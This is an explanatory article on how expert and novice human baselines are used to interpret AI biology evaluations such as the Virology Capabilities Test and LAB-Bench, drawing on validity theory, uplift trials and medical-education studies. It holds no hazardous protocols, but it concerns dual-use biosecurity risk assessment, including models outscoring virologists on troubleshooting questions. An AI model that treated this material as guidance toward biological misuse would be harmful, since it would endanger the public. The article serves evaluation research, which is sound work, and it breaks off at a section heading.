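# What expert–novice score gaps show about biology tests used to assess AI risk

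## What are human scores used for in biology tests of AI?

A biology evaluation is a set of tasks for measuring what an AI model, or a person using one, can do in biology. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them run biology evaluations before releasing a new model, and government institutes and specialist groups run their own. A model that can help a student work out why an experiment failed might also help someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the evaluation results to judge how likely that is and what safeguards the model needs.

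A model's test score alone is hard to use for assessing risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a model that scores 60%, where a reader cannot tell from the number what it means for real-world risk. So evaluators give the same tasks to people working without AI help. The expert baseline is the score of trained scientists, and the novice baseline is the score of people without relevant training. The expert–novice gap is the expert baseline minus the novice baseline on the same tasks.

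Collecting these scores involves paying people to do the tasks and checking that they don't use AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of biology tasks that a model carries out on a computer with software tools. Its developers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, allowed them five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. The developers told the biologists not to use AI, then checked screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with answers from AI models.

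Evaluators usually treat the expert baseline as the mark of high competence, and the novice baseline can serve as a floor. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a troubleshooting test, and the evaluators commit in advance to treating any lower score by a model as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level ability. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has that ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

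### Question sets, written plans and laboratory trials

Question sets are the easiest format to run, and a developer can rerun them on every new model. Two well-known ones are the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test as 322 scenario-based questions by PhD-level virologists. LAB-Bench covers practical research tasks across biology. Usually a standalone model takes the test, meaning it answers the questions with no person involved.

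Many of these sets use multi-select questions. Each question lists several statements, often between four and ten, and a test-taker gets the mark only for choosing every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get a six-statement question fully right only about 26% of the time (0.8^6), compared with less than 2% for someone who flips a coin for each statement. Experts who score 20 or 30% on such a test may therefore still know a good deal about each question.

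In a written planning task, people research a task and write a plan for carrying it out, which specialists then grade. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each person completed five tasks, and graders who did not know which answers were written with AI help scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 10.

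Laboratory trials take place in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab to carry out a routine procedure over about three days. Three of the five who had an AI model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Ten people are too few to show whether the model caused the difference, and staff helped participants who got stuck. But the trial recorded whether the experiment worked, which no question set does.

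Companies often plan to combine the formats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. That framework includes a comparison of language models with experts on written questions and, as a more ambitious step, "realistic but safe" laboratory experiments by people with and without a model.

### Why evaluators use stand-in tasks

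It would be irresponsible to ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen to test whether a chatbot helps, so evaluators choose harmless tasks that seem to need the same abilities. Even written tasks can be risky, because the question or the marking scheme may contain dangerous information. OpenAI withheld its full task list for this reason, and built each task around a different process and agent so that no participant would finish with a connected set of answers.

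For laboratory work, Romero-Severson and colleagues list safety as the first criterion for a good task. The procedure should not use hazardous materials or be able to produce them through a likely mistake, which matters when participants are beginners. The task should also resemble what a plausible attacker would need to do, and be hard enough that almost nobody succeeds without AI, since otherwise there is no room to see a benefit. These criteria conflict. Their own procedure was safe, but they judged it too easy because participants without AI got through most of it with some help.

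Little is known about how well a harmless task stands in for a harmful one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether scores on one safe task predict scores on similar safe tasks before extending the result to a dangerous one. That would help, but applying the result to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation. Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues were especially doubtful about tasks based on written plans, which many considered a highly dubious proxy for a realistic threat.

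### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose an evaluator gives the same set of questions to four kinds of test-taker. Unaided novices score 5%, experts 22%, a model on its own 44%, and novices who can consult the model 28%. These numbers are invented but fairly close to the results of real studies. Three of the differences between these scores matter.

| Comparison | Scores | Difference | Question |
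|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against unaided novice | 22 − 5 | 17 points | Does the test pick out trained people? |
| Standalone model against expert | 44 − 22 | 22 points | How good is the model, beside trained people? |
| Aided novice against unaided novice | 28 − 5 | 23 points | What does the model add for an untrained person? |

The 17 points are the expert–novice gap, which is evidence about the questions. No AI is involved in it, so it stays the same whichever model the evaluator tests next. The 22 points are evidence about the model. They would look just as impressive if novices also scored 22, but then the questions would not distinguish trained people from untrained people. The 23 points measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI model, compared with other resources such as the internet. Uplift can be zero even when the model is excellent, if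 people ask it the wrong things, ignore its good answers or could have found the same answers on the web.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, collected all four scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a multi-select set about laboratory methods, novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, experts 31.0%, standalone models 41.1% on average, and novices with access to several models 41.3%. On a molecular biology set, a standalone model scored 49.2% and experts 32.5%, but novices who could use such models scored only 25.3%. The model's lead over experts on that set did not predict how the aided novices would do.

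Published summaries often put these numbers side by side. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, groups a model's score of 43.8% against experts' 22.1% with a 4.16-fold uplift for novices as "reported gaps", and warns readers to keep the limits of the tests in mind. The first result compares a model with experts, and the second, from Zhang and colleagues, compares novices with and without AI, so neither is an expert–novice gap. The 4.16 also appears to be a ratio of odds, since Zhang and colleagues give an odds-ratio interval for it. In plain accuracy, the novices went from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times as many right answers.

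Ratios need some care. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the aided score by the unaided score, which gives 28 ÷ 5 = 5.6 for the invented numbers. An aided score of 5.6 and an unaided score of 1 would give the same ratio, though the aided person would still get nearly every question wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also advise testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, which is more useful. The model-alone score helps an evaluator see whether a person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Their minimum design does not include a separate group of experts, because uplift can be measured without one.

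The newest results still rely heavily on comparing models with experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that its Beam model scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert reference of 31%. The other twelve models in the comparison also beat the experts, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. Beam scored 48.5% on the molecular biology set, where the expert reference is 33%, but the company cautions that this score does not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experiments.

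Reflection AI also ran a planning trial with twenty people from non-scientific backgrounds. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model, and seventeen scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial directly compares only the two models. The low scores still limit how large the average uplift could be, since unaided people could not have scored below zero. But one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and for misuse a single success may matter more than the average.

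### From a score gap to a claim about harm

When developers or evaluators cite an expert–novice gap as a reason to take a test seriously, they are relying on a chain of four inferences, usually without spelling it out:

1. Experts score much higher than novices, so the task needs training.
2. The task needs training, so it measures practical skill.
3. The task measures practical skill, so a model that scores well has that skill.
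4. The model has that skill, so it could help someone cause harm.

Whether such a chain holds is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of test scores. Evidence can support one use of a test better than another. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it raises too many false alarms and often leads to treatment that does no good, but it remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. A biology evaluation could likewise be a good way to rank models but a poor way to estimate danger.

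Cook and Hatala also describe a scheme by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which breaks any use of a test into assumptions that can be checked separately. These are that the marks capture the performance, the sample of questions represents the wider subject, performance on the test reflects performance in real life, and real-life performance justifies the decision. Cook and Hatala list comparisons of experts with novices as one kind of evidence about real-life performance, along with others such as correlation with measures taken in a real setting. Checking a test by seeing whether groups believed to differ in a skill also differ in score is called a known-groups comparison.

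A gap between expert and novice scores does not necessarily mean that a test requires training, because a confound, some other difference between the groups, could explain it. Experts may read technical English faster, search the literature better or try harder. The biologists who took *ABC-Bench* had to have at least two years of Python experience, so novices who cannot program would score lower even if the biology were trivial. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving the coding tasks to novices who already knew Python.

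Training gives people vocabulary and textbook facts as well as practical skill, so a quiz on the names of enzymes would separate biologists from everyone else without measuring whether anyone can run an experiment. Evaluators most want to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. If they are right, a test that experts pass because of what they have read measures the less important part of their advantage.

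Test scores are harder to interpret for models than for people. A virologist who answers troubleshooting questions well has usually also done the laboratory work, which is partly why the score is informative. A model has done no laboratory work. It may have learned the relevant reasoning from text, or its training data may have included very similar questions, which would inflate its score. Even if it has learned the reasoning, it can only give advice that someone else must carry out.

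To cause harm, a person using the model would need intent, materials and enough manual skill to follow instructions, and would have to do better with the model than with a search engine. An expert–novice gap measures none of these things. Uplift trials directly compare using a model with using a search engine, but so far mostly on written tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that whether their results transfer to the wet lab is an urgent open question, and OpenAI noted in 2024 that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

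## How strong is the evidence when experts outscore novices?

Comparing experts' scores with novices' is a known-groups comparison, a method psychologists used long before anyone tested an AI model on biology. In one early case, Thurstone and Chave checked their questionnaire on attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who did not go to church, and the two groups scored differently. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use this example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* to explain what such a comparison can show. Going to church is only loosely related to approving of it, because some people attend out of habit and some believers stay at home. The difference in scores therefore could not prove that the questionnaire measured attitude, but equal scores would have been a good reason to doubt that it did.

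Cronbach and Meehl used the term "constructs" for attributes that nobody can observe directly. Anxiety is one, and their examples include the "ability to plan experiments". A tester who wants to predict something observable, such as next year's exam results, can wait and see whether high scorers do better. A construct has no single outcome to check scores against, so the tester has to gather indirect evidence, and a comparison between groups is one of the easiest kinds to get. Evaluators who want to know whether a biology test measures tacit knowledge face much the same problem.

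A very close match between scores and groups can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl point out that older children generally do better on intelligence tests, but they would be suspicious of a question whose answers correlated 0.95 with age in a primary school. Children of the same age differ in intelligence, and a question that tracks age so closely can reflect almost none of those differences.

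Later writers treated group comparisons as one kind of validity evidence among several. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a single judgment with six aspects, one of which is the relation between scores and outside measures. American testing bodies adopted a version with five sources of evidence as their standard in 1999 and again in 2014. Cook and Hatala list these sources as the test's content, how people produce their answers, the internal structure of the scores, relationships with other variables, and the consequences of using the test. Comparisons of experts with novices belong under relationships with other variables, so a tester who has only a group comparison has no evidence from the other four sources.

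### How medical schools use the method

Medical educators rely heavily on known-groups comparisons to check simulators, which let trainees practise on a model or in virtual reality instead of on a patient. Examiners want to know whether a trainee who scores well on the simulator can do the real procedure, and they usually check by having beginners and experienced doctors do the same simulated task. Cook and Hatala report that 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based tests (73%) compared experts with novices, and 138 of those 306 gave no other validity evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared the scores with a separate measure. Cook and Hatala suspect that researchers choose the group comparison partly because the data are easy to obtain.

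A test can appear to separate experts from novices almost perfectly. In *Simulation-based assessment of upper abdominal ultrasound skills*, novices had a median score of 25.7% and experts 85.1%. The researchers set a pass mark with the contrasting-groups method, which draws a curve of each group's scores and puts the mark where the curves cross. At the resulting mark of 50.9%, all the experts passed and all the novices failed. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator*, which tested surgery for a broken wrist, used the same method and also separated the two groups completely.

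Such results are good evidence that a simulator's scores are not random. It is much less clear whether they are evidence that the simulator measures surgical or ultrasound skill, and Cook (2015), in *Much ado about differences*, argues that such comparisons add little.

### Rival explanations for a gap

Cook's main objection is confounding. Cook presents a set of scores in which staff physicians outscore trainees, and points out that the scores could measure skill in heart medicine, skill in lung medicine, or the number of grey hairs. Senior doctors have more of all three, so nobody could tell from unlabelled scores which one was measured.

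Testers can rule out the most far-fetched explanations for a score gap by reading the questions. Nobody who reads a set of virology questions will think that it measures grey hair. But reading the questions helps much less against plausible explanations. Cook and Hatala imagine a test of suturing, the stitching of wounds, that in fact only measures how well people keep their instruments sterile. Senior doctors would beat medical students on it, and because everything about the test looked surgical, the investigator might well wrongly conclude that it measured suturing.

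A biology question about why an experiment failed looks practical, but one scientist may answer it correctly by remembering a week of failed experiments and another by remembering a paragraph in a manual. An outside reader can't tell from the question which kind of memory it needs. Virologists have also sat many more exams than untrained volunteers and may care more about a test of their own profession, and both differences could raise their scores.

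Adding more people to a study does not remove the other differences between experts and novices. A study of 2,000 people will measure the score gap more precisely than a study of 20, but its experts will still have read more, sat more exams and cared more about the result than its novices.

### When the expected gap is missing

The absence of a gap is more informative than its presence. If a test measures a skill that experts have and novices lack, the experts should score higher. When they don't, something is wrong with the test, the choice of groups, or the assumption that the groups differ in that skill. Cook and Hatala call this failure powerful evidence against the validity of the scores. Cook concludes that such comparisons are most interesting when they fail to separate groups that should differ, or separate groups that should not.

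Cook's example of a failure is the checklists that examiners use to mark clinical reasoning. In a common type of medical exam, trainees do a short task at each of several stations, such as questioning a patient. The examiner can tick off each question and action on a checklist, or use a rating scale to judge the whole performance. Researchers found that checklist scores did not rise with expertise as they should have. This is probably because checklists often give marks for thoroughness, a weakness that Cook and Hatala also describe. An experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis after a few well-chosen questions and lose marks for the questions left out. A marking scheme for written laboratory plans could have the same flaw if it gave marks for steps that an experienced scientist would think too obvious to write down.

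A finding of no gap between experts and novices also needs checking. Wood and Pugh, two researchers at the University of Ottawa, noticed that the accepted belief in medical education that checklists fail to capture growing expertise rested mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They looked at 27 stations from three rounds of an exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Wood and Pugh concluded that checklists can capture growing expertise.

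An evaluator who finds no gap between experts and novices on a biology test should look for ordinary causes before rejecting it. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The questions may have been so hard that nearly everyone scored close to zero, which happens easily with multi-select questions, or so easy that nearly everyone got full marks. The experts may also have come from the wrong specialty.

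### Why extreme groups make a test look better

The people in a known-groups comparison usually differ much more in skill than the people who will later take the test. Few exams are meant for both first-year students and senior doctors. A teacher normally wants to know which students in a class with similar training are ready for the next step, which is harder to detect. Trying a test only on extreme groups inflates its apparent accuracy, a problem called spectrum bias.

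On the ultrasound test, the highest-scoring novice got 40.5% and the lowest-scoring expert got 56.8%, so nobody in either group scored near the pass mark of 50.9%. But a trainee halfway through a course might well score 48% or 53%, and the pass mark will matter most for trainees like that. The perfect separation of novices from experts doesn't show how often the test would judge those trainees correctly.

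Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, estimated the size of the effect in medicine from 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. Some studies tried a test on people already known to be ill and on a separate group of healthy people, while others tried it on the mixture of patients that doctors actually see. The studies with separate groups made the tests look better by a factor of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

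Cook describes this as overestimating accuracy by a factor of three, but the factor applies to the diagnostic odds ratio, not to the percentage of correct results. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the same odds among people who are not ill. If a test appears to be right for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, the odds are 9 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, so the ratio is 81. If the true ratio is a third of that, 27, the test is really right about 84% of the time. A weaker test loses more accuracy. One that appears to be right 70% of the time would really be right about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

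These are averages for medical tests, and the size of the inflation varies a lot from one test to another, so the factor of three does not transfer directly to biology questions. But the reasons for the inflation also apply to biology tests. Severe illness is easier to detect than mild illness, and healthy volunteers rarely have the other conditions that cause false alarms. Similarly, a professor of virology is easy to tell apart from a person who last studied science at school. The people of most interest for misuse may be somewhere in between, such as biology graduates who have taken a few laboratory courses. A test could have a very large expert–novice gap and still be poor at telling a capable graduate from one who would fail.

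#### Averages and individuals

A gap between two averages also gives limited information about any one person. Suppose 100 novices average 50 points and 100 experts average 60, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large between groups of that size. But if an examiner classified everyone above 55 as an expert and everyone below 55 as a novice, about 37% of each group would be misclassified.

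How much an expert–novice gap matters as evidence depends on how the scores will be used. Radkowitsch, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, built a computer simulation in which an internist asks a radiologist to examine a patient. They tested it on medical students at two levels of knowledge and on practising doctors. They argued that a difference between groups was their most important evidence because it was closest to the simulation's planned use, in experiments comparing the average scores of groups of learners. That seems right, although it does not deal with confounds. It is also little help to AI evaluators, who usually want to interpret the score of one model.

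#### Reliability

Mixing experts and novices can also distort a test's reliability, which is roughly the share of the variance in people's scores (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from lasting differences between them rather than from luck. Suppose that within each group, lasting differences and luck each contribute a variance of 25. The reliability within each group is then 25 ÷ 50, or 0.50, which is poor.

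Suppose the experts average 20 points more than the novices, and a researcher calculates a single reliability figure for an equal mixture of the two groups. Each group's average is 10 points from the overall average, which adds 10², or 100, to the lasting variance. Reliability becomes 125 ÷ 150, or 0.83. The test is still as poor as before at ranking experts against each other, though most readers would consider 0.83 respectable. Cook calls this practice a serious conceptual flaw, because reliability should describe differences within the kind of group that will take the test.

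### What the method is good for

Cook does not tell researchers to stop making these comparisons, which are simple, cheap and quick. They also have high statistical power, meaning a small study has a good chance of detecting a real difference. If experts score 1.5 standard deviations above novices, a study with about ten people in each group will usually detect the gap. Comparing the two groups is a sensible first check for a new biology evaluation because it can expose a bad test before anyone spends months on it.

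A hypothetical example can show how strong the evidence from a score gap is. Suppose an evaluator has a new set of laboratory questions and thinks scores depend mainly on practical skill, book knowledge or effort. In reality scores would depend on a mixture, but treating these as alternatives keeps the arithmetic simple. The evaluator starts with a probability for each and estimates how likely a clear expert–novice gap would be in each case. Experts should almost certainly do better if the test measures practical skill or book knowledge. A gap is less certain if it mostly measures effort, because novices sometimes try just as hard.

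| What scores mainly depend on | Starting probability | Chance of a gap | Probability after a gap | Probability after no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical skill | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Book knowledge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Effort | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

To find the probabilities after a gap, the evaluator multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a gap, which gives 0.38, 0.36 and 0.12. These add up to 0.86, so the probability of practical skill is 0.38 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.44. Finding the hoped-for gap raises that probability only from 0.40 to 0.44, because a gap was almost as likely under the book-knowledge explanation as under the practical-skill one.

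If no gap appears, the evaluator instead uses the probabilities of finding no gap, which are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The products are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, so the probability assigned to practical skill falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.14. Finding no gap lowers that probability by 26 points, while finding the hoped-for gap raises it by only 4.

The example slightly understates the method's value because it leaves out the possibility that the test is broken. New questions can be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the marking key. Suppose the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.30 to the test being broken, 0.30 each to it measuring practical skill or book knowledge, and 0.10 to it measuring effort, and thinks a broken test would produce a gap only 5% of the time. A gap then cuts the probability that the test is broken from 0.30 to about 0.02. The probability for practical skill rises to 0.45,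 which is a useful gain, but the probability for book knowledge rises to 0.43, so the evaluator still can't tell which of the two the test measures.

### Stronger designs

To separate practical skill from book knowledge, the evaluator needs people who have one without the other, such as computational biologists who regularly read laboratory papers but do no bench work. Suppose the evaluator in the first example has already found a gap and now gives the questions to these biologists, with the same pay and time limit as the bench experts. If scores depend on practical skill, the computational biologists should do much worse than the bench experts, say with a probability of 0.90. If scores depend on book knowledge or effort, the two groups should do about equally well, and the probability that the computational biologists do much worse is only 0.10.

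If the readers fall well behind, the evaluator multiplies the earlier products of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.12 by 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10. That gives 0.342, 0.036 and 0.012, so the probability of practical skill is about 0.88. If the readers keep up with the bench experts, that probability would instead be about 0.08. Either result would be much stronger evidence than the original gap, because the explanations lead to different predictions this time.

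The gain from the third group depends on how little bench experience its members have. Most people who read laboratory papers for a living have taken laboratory courses, and some will have spent years at a bench. If the chances of the readers falling well behind were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, the same result would raise the probability of practical skill only to about 0.54. An evaluator could improve on this by adding the opposite group, such as experienced technicians who do bench work every day but seldom read papers. They should score high if the test measures practical skill, but not if it measures book knowledge.

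Real results would often fall in the middle. Take the earlier invented scores of 5% for novices and 22% for experts, and suppose the readers score 15%. About 10 of the 17 points in the expert–novice gap would be associated with reading, effort and other things that the readers share with the experts. The other 7 would be associated with bench experience, or with anything else that still separates the readers from the experts. This split is rough, but more useful than knowing only the total gap.

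#### Looking for differences that should not exist

Testers can also look for a gap where the proposed interpretation predicts none. Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test meant to measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its scores agree with other signs of anxiety, including how tense students seem to their friends. A sceptic suggests that the test really measures academic ambition. If so, scores should also be related to social class, career aims and values. The tester finds almost no relation with any of these, so it is fairly safe to reject the sceptic's explanation.

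An evaluator could give biologists and novices questions in the same format about a subject neither group has studied, such as boiler repair. If the biologists still score much higher, then effort, reading speed or general test-taking ability probably accounts for part of their lead in biology. The evaluator could also compare virologists who grew up speaking English with equally experienced virologists who did not. A large difference would suggest that the wording of the questions affects scores more than it should.

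These checks work only if the study is large enough to detect a real difference. With five people in each group, finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups are alike.

#### Comparing scores with another measure of skill

Cook prefers to test people similar to those who will take the test in practice, rather than extreme groups, and check whether their scores correlate with an independent measure of the same skill, taken at the same time or later. For lumbar puncture, in which a doctor uses a needle to take fluid from around the spine, Cook and Hatala would compare trainees' scores on a simulator with assessments of the same trainees working on real patients. Because all the trainees have similar training, a correlation can't come merely from the difference between students and senior doctors.

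The biology version would give written questions to, say, 100 graduates with similar training, then observe how well they carry out a harmless procedure in a wet lab. This would test much more directly whether written scores go with success in the laboratory, which is what evaluators want to know. The second measure should be different in kind from the first, since two multiple-choice tests might agree only because some people are good at that format.

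A correlation can still be confounded, since more diligent graduates might do better both on paper and at the bench. Random assignment deals with this better, if the evaluator can afford to train people. Half of a group of beginners could take a bench course while the other half spend the same hours reading about the same techniques, and then everyone would take the test. Random assignment would spread diligent people about evenly across the two halves, so a clear lead for the bench group would be hard to explain without something they had learned at the bench.

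The second measure can be imperfect. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable, and they trusted the mercury column partly because it roughly agreed with touch. They came to rely on the thermometer instead once it proved more regular. A supervisor's opinion of someone's laboratory work is also a rough measure, but if scores on a biology test showed no relation to it among people with similar training, that would be a reason to question the test.

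The main drawback is the resources required. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, compared with about 20 in total for the large expert–novice gap described earlier. Each of the 85 would also need laboratory time and someone to judge their work.

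## How were the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench built and compared with experts?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biology tests that AI companies report and found that the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench were among the three public tests companies used most. The developers of both tests announced them with scores from human experts but no novice baseline, although the developers of the virology test did use untrained people to help choose the questions.

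### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. SecureBio's staff thought exam-style questions missed a major part of laboratory work, which is figuring out why an experiment failed and what to try next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that virologists pick up much of this tacit knowledge from colleagues, and that the test is meant to measure it.

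SecureBio recruited virologists to write questions for the Virology Capabilities Test, many by email and others at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six years on average. They submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. There were 68 contributors, but AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week of the test's release, gives the number as 57. The reason for the difference is unclear.

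Other virologists reviewed and edited each question. The review was double-blind, so writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. People without expertise in virology then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Peer review and the novice test together removed more than a third of the submitted questions, but SecureBio's announcement doesn't give separate numbers for the two steps.

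A question on the Virology Capabilities Test typically describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks which of several factors the researcher should change. Cai (2025) explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio wants each of its evaluations to measure one specific capability. The virology test therefore covers only virology methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

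#### The experts' 22.1%

For the expert baseline, virologists answered questions that SecureBio had matched to the areas they named as their strongest. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, add that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from their own colleagues. No expert received a question they had helped write or review. Experts scored 22.1% on average.

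Multi-select marking partly explains why specialists scored so low on questions in their own field. On six-statement questions, a virologist could score 22% while judging about 78% of the statements correctly.

Individual virologists still matched the answer key less often than SecureBio had expected. Each answer in the key is what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem. The questions may be so hard that a single specialist is often wrong. Alternatively, some problems may have more than one defensible answer, and the key contains only the one that the writer and reviewers preferred. In that case, the expert baseline partly measures how often virologists agree with each other. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. Those disagreements are another reason to doubt the key, but they don't show whether the key or the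 models were right.

The ban on asking colleagues probably lowered the score too. SecureBio says that researchers who get stuck show their results to several colleagues, and the test is meant to simulate this kind of consultation. The 22.1% score therefore reflects virologists working alone for up to half an hour. They might do a good deal better with a day to work on the problem and colleagues to consult.

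By contrast, matching questions to specialties probably raises expert scores. A virologist who has spent years on one group of methods would probably score lower on all 322 questions than on a set chosen to suit that experience. A model usually answers every question, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose this kind of difference between the human test and the AI test. Matching also affects the expert–novice gap. Novices have no specialty to match, so the gap compares specialists on their best subjects with untrained people on whatever questions they are given.

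### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. It designed the test to track progress toward AI systems that can do research, not to measure risk. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) announced 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. FutureHouse published 80% of them and kept the rest private to check later whether a model had simply memorised the public ones. The counts below are for the public questions and come from Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a version of the test for running on new models.

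| Category | What the test-taker does | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Finds and reasons about results in research papers | 199 |
| SuppQA | Finds information in papers' supplementary files | 82 |
| FigQA | Interprets a scientific figure | 181 |
| TableQA | Interprets a table | 244 |
| DbQA | Looks up information in biological databases | 520 |
| SeqQA | Works with DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
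| ProtocolQA | Finds the problem in a laboratory procedure | 108 |
| Cloning Scenarios | Works through a long problem about assembling DNA | 33 |

Database and sequence questions make up 57% of LAB-Bench's public set, while ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, the two categories closest to laboratory troubleshooting, make up 7%. An average over all the questions would mostly reflect looking things up and handling sequences, so the category scores are more useful for assessing practical skill.

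FutureHouse made the ProtocolQA questions by adding errors to published laboratory procedures. The test-taker has to work out what went wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that these added errors resemble the ones people make in real laboratories. They also point out that someone planning an attack could just read the correct published version.

The second objection also affects the human scores. People taking LAB-Bench could use any tool except AI chat, so even someone with no laboratory training could in principle find the original procedure online and compare it with the altered one. SecureBio's web-search filter would have caught questions like this, but Rodriques describes no such filter for LAB-Bench.

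FutureHouse has since changed some of this in a successor test, LABBench2. In the paper on the new test, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that LAB-Bench used multiple choice to make marking easier and that some of its tasks were unrealistic. For example, it showed people a figure without the paper it came from. LABBench2 mostly asks for written answers, and some of its procedures come from experts' unpublished work, so nobody can look them up.

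#### Scores from people who skipped questions

Rodriques reports that people outperformed the AI models of mid-2024 in nearly every LAB-Bench category. The comparison was uneven because several categories depend on tools, and FutureHouse ran the models without any. Experts averaged 79% on ProtocolQA, according to AI Frontiers.

Experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and averaged 22.1% on the virology test, but the tests are scored differently, so this does not mean that ProtocolQA is easier for them. On LAB-Bench a person picks one option, while on the virology test a person has to judge every statement correctly. Someone guessing among four options will be right 25% of the time, compared with about 6% for someone guessing at four separate statements. Rodriques also warns that models can rule out unlikely options and guess among the rest, and people can do the same. Untrained people can therefore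 score higher by guessing on LAB-Bench, which leaves less room for an expert–novice gap.

The human scores are least reliable for the 41 Cloning Scenarios, of which 33 are public. FutureHouse expected each one to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. Many of the people it asked skipped the questions because they decided they weren't worth the time. Rodriques warns that the baseline may therefore be "unreasonably low" for trained molecular biologists.

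Skipping questions can distort a LAB-Bench result. Each question has an "insufficient information" option, and the test is scored on accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), coverage (the share attempted) and precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly). If skipping a question counts the same as choosing "insufficient information", a biologist who attempts 16 of 40 long questions and gets 12 right has an accuracy of 30% (12 ÷ 40), coverage of 40% (16 ÷ 40) and precision of 75% (12 ÷ 16).

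This biologist's true ability could lie almost anywhere between 30% and 75%. The 30% accuracy figure counts every question the biologist didn't bother to answer as wrong. The 75% precision figure is probably too high, because people tend to skip the questions that look hardest. Getting a better estimate requires giving people an incentive to finish the test.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated human participants can produce an artificially low baseline, making a model look more dangerous than it is. Cloning Scenarios are a clear case where this could happen. Laurent and colleagues report that models have now passed the human score on them, but repeat the warning about how FutureHouse obtained that score.

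Rodriques expected the problem to get worse and suggested that human baselines might stop being meaningful for harder tasks. That seems too pessimistic to me only if someone pays for the experts' time, which is expensive when a question takes a specialist an hour.

### Which groups the developers compared

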